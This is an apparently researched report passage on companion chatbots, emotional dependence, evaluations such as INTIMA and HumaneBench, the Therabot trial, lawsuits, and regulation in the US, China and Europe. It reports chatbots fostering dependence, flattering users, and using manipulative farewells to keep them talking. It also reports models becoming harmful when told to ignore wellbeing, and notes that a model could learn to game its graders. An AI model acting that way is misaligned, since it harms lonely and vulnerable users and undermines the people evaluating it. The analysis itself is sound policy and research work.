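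In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The model answers that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them, and that the user deserves connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply is kind and fairly candid, but because it ends with a question, a reward model trained to lengthen conversations, like Chai's, might also have scored it well.

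OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| Evidence | Compared with | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 95% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% |

The 95% comes from OpenAI's scores for the two models, which rose from 0.507 to 0.976, so the share of failures fell from 49.3% to 2.4%. The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which should have been easier to beat than the original GPT-5 because OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 made progress on unhealthy reliance. The two tests used different conversations, which may explain some of the gap. But OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may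 also have learned to write replies that the automated graders score highly. The clinicians' judgments are also imperfect, since they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies across the sensitive topics.

All three figures describe the chatbot's replies rather than their effect on users. A man could get an exemplary answer every night and still talk to ChatGPT instead of ringing his brother. The better evidence that such training helps users is Kirk's month-long trial, in which users of a less relationship-seeking chatbot were less likely to come to want it more while liking it less. The main drawback is that people already attached to the old model may grieve when it changes.

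OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. The scores have not risen steadily. In figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the reasoning version of GPT-5.1, released a month earlier, scored just under 0.8, and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 scored about 0.95. OpenAI warned that the tests might change, so scores from different months may not be comparable. Still, a model can get worse on emotional reliance when a company improves it in other ways, and users could notice this only from the published scores.

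### Testing whether chatbots set boundaries

Outside researchers have built their own tests. In 2025, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face published INTIMA, a set of 368 messages of the kind people send to a companion chatbot, such as telling it that they love it. Graders classify each reply as encouraging companionship, maintaining a boundary or neither. The researchers tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, and all four encouraged companionship far more often than they maintained boundaries.

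HumaneBench, released in November 2025 by the group Building Humane Technology, tests models with 800 situations, some involving people who have been chatting for hours or avoiding real tasks. Models did better when instructed to put users' wellbeing first, but about two-thirds became actively harmful when instructed to disregard it. Many app makers build on another company's model and write their own instructions for it, so a model's good score under its original maker's instructions is weak evidence of how it will behave in a companion app.

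Newer models have replaced those in both tests. The tests also mostly grade single replies, a limitation that using newer models would not remove. Anderson and colleagues argue that such tests give too little weight to harms that build up over time, including regret and gradual over-reliance. They describe a reported case in which a user asked for a sanity check and admitted to growing stress, and the chatbot carried on with the same story. Each reply in such a conversation may look friendly on its own.

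A high boundary score is not always good for the user. A chatbot could get one by answering every mention of love or loneliness with a stiff statement that it is a language model. In Kirk's trial, the coldest version upset some people who said goodbye to it.

### Break reminders

ChatGPT now suggests a break during long sessions, and several laws require something similar. These reminders are meant to give people a chance to notice that they would rather be doing something else. OpenAI does not seem to have published any results on whether people stop or are glad they did.

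Legally required reminders probably start too late to reach most of the people in the trials. New York's law requires a reminder every three hours, and China's rules require one after two hours. Kirk's participants talked for only five to ten minutes at a time, and even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged less than half an hour a day. Almost none of these people would have seen a two-hour reminder, so it can at best help a different group, such as people who talk for hours late at night.

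An earlier reminder might reach more people but interrupt someone describing a death. Companies could find the best timing cheaply by randomly assigning users to see a reminder after 20, 60 or 120 minutes. They would need to ask those users the next day how they slept and whether they were glad of the interruption, because a shorter session is not in itself a benefit.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

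Many lawmakers want chatbots to remind users regularly that they are talking to a machine. These reminders help people who have been misled, but should do less for those who already know, as most users of companion chatbots and griefbots appear to.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and communication, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human could harm users. Someone who feels that a chatbot is their only support may feel even more alone after a reminder. They also worry that reminders could worsen the despair of someone who longs to be with a companion that can't exist in the human world.

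The argument is plausible but mostly untested. Rubin's experiments offer indirect support, since people felt less comforted by the same words when they thought an AI had written them. A reminder might therefore make the chatbot less comforting without giving the person anyone else to talk to. It might also weaken the attachment and make human company more appealing. Researchers could separate these effects by randomly varying reminders among regular companion users for a few months and measuring their loneliness and the time they spend with people.

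China's rules require providers to show users a prominent reminder when they notice signs of overdependence or addiction. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, the reminder is most likely to hurt these users.

### Prompts towards other people

A chatbot can also suggest that someone ring a friend, join a group or see a doctor. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do this when conversations show emotional reliance. The closest experimental support is the study in which people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to have it. That chatbot helped with a specific conversation the person already needed to have, which is more useful than general advice to see people. General advice may only remind a housebound man who has outlived his friends of the company he lacks.

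Designers also have to decide when a safeguard should step in. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring patterns of overreliance instead of single messages. At the rate they found, a chatbot that reacted to every sign of overreliance would interrupt a user with a chat history of median length about twice, and a user with one of mean length about twenty times. Few people would put up with that, and those who left might choose an app without safeguards.

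The researchers found that freely available language models could satisfactorily detect 12 of the 14 behaviours they linked to overreliance, though some behaviours came from so few users that the result may not hold more widely. Detecting these behaviours requires software to read people's most private conversations for signs of dependence, and a company could use the same signs to identify the customers least likely to leave.

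### Limits on children's conversations

Character.AI made the most drastic change for minors. In October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November but could still use more structured features, such as making stories. In the meantime, it limited their chat to two hours a day. The ban should prevent new attachments on that app, provided the company can tell who is under 18, but no published study seems to have examined what its teenage users did next. Some may have seen friends more, while others may have lied about their age or moved to an AI assistant.

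Removing access could also leave some young people with no one to confide in, since most of those who ask a chatbot for help when upset have told no one. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that blanket bans and age checks repeat failed approaches to social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. There is too little evidence to settle this, but a company could close open-ended chat gradually and offer each user a human helpline as it does so.

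### A chatbot built for treatment

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College designed the chatbot Therabot as a treatment. They trained it on therapy conversations that their team had written, so it learned to imitate good practice rather than to win users' approval. In 2025 they published a randomised trial with 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

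In the Therabot group, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% and anxiety symptoms by 31%. Depression improved by over 0.8 standard deviations more than in the waiting-list group, a far larger difference than any lasting effect of companions on loneliness. Participants used Therabot for about six hours, roughly 13 minutes a day, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist. People can therefore improve while having a strong bond with a chatbot.

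Comparing Therabot with a waiting list makes the result look better than some other comparisons would. People waiting for treatment may put off seeking help elsewhere, and they know they have received nothing. We can't tell how much of the benefit came from Therabot's methods and how much from having a responsive chatbot to talk to every day. A comparison group that used an ordinary AI assistant for the same amount of time would have helped to separate the two.

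Staff also read the conversations. They stepped in 15 times because a participant might be at risk and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. A research team can manage that rate, which is about one intervention for every four users. At the same rate, a service with a million users would need more than 250,000 interventions, although a general audience would probably need fewer per person than people with these conditions. The trial is good evidence for a supervised treatment but weak evidence for an unsupervised companion that advertises itself as supportive. It also did not set out to treat loneliness or grief.

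### Lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of her claims, he became deeply attached to a chatbot character, withdrew from other activities and experienced the character as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

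The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT fostered his dependence on it and contributed to his suicide, and OpenAI denies responsibility. In November 2025 seven more plaintiffs sued the company, alleging that it had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic. Most of these cases concern adults. We can't infer from these allegations how often such harm occurs, but a trial can force a company to disclose documents about training and testing that outsiders would otherwise never see.

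### American states

New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots (DLA Piper, 2025). Its law took effect in November 2025 and covers users of all ages. Operators must have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users that the chatbot is not human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and to maintain a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm. For users known to be minors, it also requires break reminders every three hours and measures against sexual content. People injured by a violation can sue, and from July 2027 operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to an analysis by the California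 Legislature. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the law probably covers some general-purpose assistants too, because it defines a companion by what it can do. Covering them is sensible, given how many people became attached to GPT-4o.

California lawmakers came close to regulating engagement directly. A version of SB 243 would have stopped operators from using unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB243*, but the legislature removed this provision before the governor signed the bill. That year he also vetoed a stricter bill, which the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) describes as banning companion chatbots for children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit interactions.

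In September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), comes closer to the research on dependence than any earlier American law in this account. From July 2027, children's accounts must by default have no long-term memory and no push notifications, and must limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

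- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to have feelings, or a special understanding of the child
- expressing romantic interest
- praising the child out of proportion to the context.

A griefbot that spoke to a child as their dead mother would have trouble meeting several of these requirements. The law also requires risk assessments and independent audits. The audit reports are confidential, but the attorney general must publish an annual report on them from 2028.

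A California State Assembly analysis of a children's chatbot bill defined "sycophantic" as validating a user "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Adam's Law instead refers to excessive praise or flattery. This final wording is easier to enforce because an inspector can look for flattery in a transcript, while proving its purpose would take evidence about training. But it does not stop a company from rewarding approval and then filtering out the most obvious compliments.

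Adam's Law may leave a gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's rules for users known to be minors, apparently on 1 January 2027, six months before most of its own protections begin.

Adults get these protections only if a company chooses not to check ages, because it must then treat everyone as a child. A widower on such an app would face a two-hour daily limit that he could not lift until the company knew he was an adult. He might find the limit insulting, and to lift it he would have to identify himself to a company that holds his most private conversations.

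Oregon and Washington also have laws taking effect on 1 January 2027 that restrict tactics such as simulating abandonment in messages to minors, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. These limits would cover some of the farewells that De Freitas's team found. By Ambrose's count, state lawmakers had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. Technology companies have tried to shape these bills and want some of their main products exempted, according to McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026). An exemption for general-purpose assistants would leave out the products that most people use for emotional support.

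### The federal government

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of their companion chatbots, limit harm to children and inform users and parents of the risks. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security. A separate FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies became public in September 2026. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) describes AI agents hacking websites as background to that investigation, so it may have little to do with companion chatbots.

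Congress has concentrated on children. The House passed a package of online safety measures in June 2026, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills, some covering chatbots, and several senators dismissed the House package as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June, responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Another bill, from July, would ban romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion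 chatbots* (2026).

None of these bills appears to have become law by December 2026. Congress could also weaken the existing protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Any benefit to lonely users would depend on whether the duty covered emotional dependence.

### China

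China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, but not to customer service, work assistants or education. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, providers must not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. They also must not design services with the aim of replacing social contact or creating dependence. These duties cover users of all ages.

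Several provisions match problems researchers have documented. When a user asks to leave, the provider must promptly end the conversation, which would rule out manipulative replies to a goodbye. Providers must give advance notice before closing a service if they can. When a user clearly expresses an intention to die by suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. That could save a life, but it could also discourage people from confiding thoughts they have told nobody else.

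China's draft rules of December 2025 would have banned simulated relatives for elderly users. The ban might have kept a lonely old woman from following financial advice from a simulated son, but it would also have stopped a widower from talking to a simulation of his wife, even if he fully understood what it was. The final rules dropped the ban. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists softer duties in its place, such as guidance on healthy use and prominent warnings. Simulated relatives and partners remain banned for minors, so a Chinese service could not offer a bereaved child a simulation of a parent.

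Adults lost access to simulations even though the rules did not require it. Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down user-built personas on about ten days' notice, two weeks after Tencent's Yuanbao had done the same. Just Security reports that some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives or partners. The rules leave it unclear what counts as continuing emotional interaction, and the companies chose to remove the riskiest feature. But ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed Doubao users to its companion app, Maoxiang, so some of their dependence may have moved there.

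The fines are small for companies of this size. The highest is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for a violation that harms someone's life or health, and Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026. The power to suspend a service is a much stronger threat and probably explains why the companies acted quickly.

Enforcing the ban on dependence will be harder. Companies must submit safety assessments that include how long people use the service, but Just Security notes that the assessments have no separate category for emotional dependence. A regulator can't tell from long sessions whether a user is content or has stopped seeing friends. In *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* (2026), the columnist Phoebe Zhang argues that policymakers should also support people who seek social comfort, which product rules cannot do.

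### Europe

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend the distortion. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

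Loneliness and grief are not on the list. A lawyer could argue that a recent widow is in a specific social situation, or rely on her age if she is old. The widow would then have to show that the chatbot changed her behaviour and that significant harm was likely, which is difficult when the average effects in trials are small. No published decision seems to have applied the ban to a companion chatbot. European regulators have had more success with data protection law, under which Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025. That case concerned the handling of personal data and the lack of age checks, not dependence.

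### Where the rules and the evidence differ

Lawmakers have good reasons to start with crises and children. A suicide is far worse than a slight rise in loneliness, and most people accept limits for children that they would resent for themselves. But many of the problems researchers describe are gradual and affect adults.

| Problem | Rules that address it |
|---|---|
| Training that rewards approval or long conversations | China bans aiming for dependence. None of the rules here requires companies to publish the signals they train on. |
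| Farewells that delay users from leaving | China for everyone; California, Oregon and Washington for minors, from 2027 |
| Emotional dependence in adults | China; in Europe, only if the company exploits a listed vulnerability and significant harm is likely |
| Short daily conversations that take the place of company | None directly, except China's general ban on damaging relationships |
| Grief when a company closes a chatbot | China requires notice |
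| False memories from a griefbot | None |

Regulating training is difficult because a reward signal can serve several purposes. A ban on thumbs-up data, for example, would also remove a useful way of finding unhelpful answers. It would be less intrusive to require companies to disclose which signals they use and what criteria a model must meet before release.

The planned official reports won't show whether the laws help lonely or grieving people. California's reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention will cover crises. The audits under Adam's Law will check compliance, so a company could pass them even if its users became lonelier.

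Researchers could still use some of the laws to study their effects. New York's reminders began in November 2025, when most states had none, so researchers could compare regular companion users there with similar users elsewhere before and after that date, but only if someone had surveyed them beforehand. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect in January 2027, which leaves a few weeks to survey teenagers there and in states without such laws before the change.

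The shutdown in China allows another comparison because the companies removed personas from everyone at once, including people who were content with them. Researchers could ask former users whether they now see more people, have moved to another app or still miss the persona. This would cover adults who did not choose to stop, a group Zhao's experiment could not reach.
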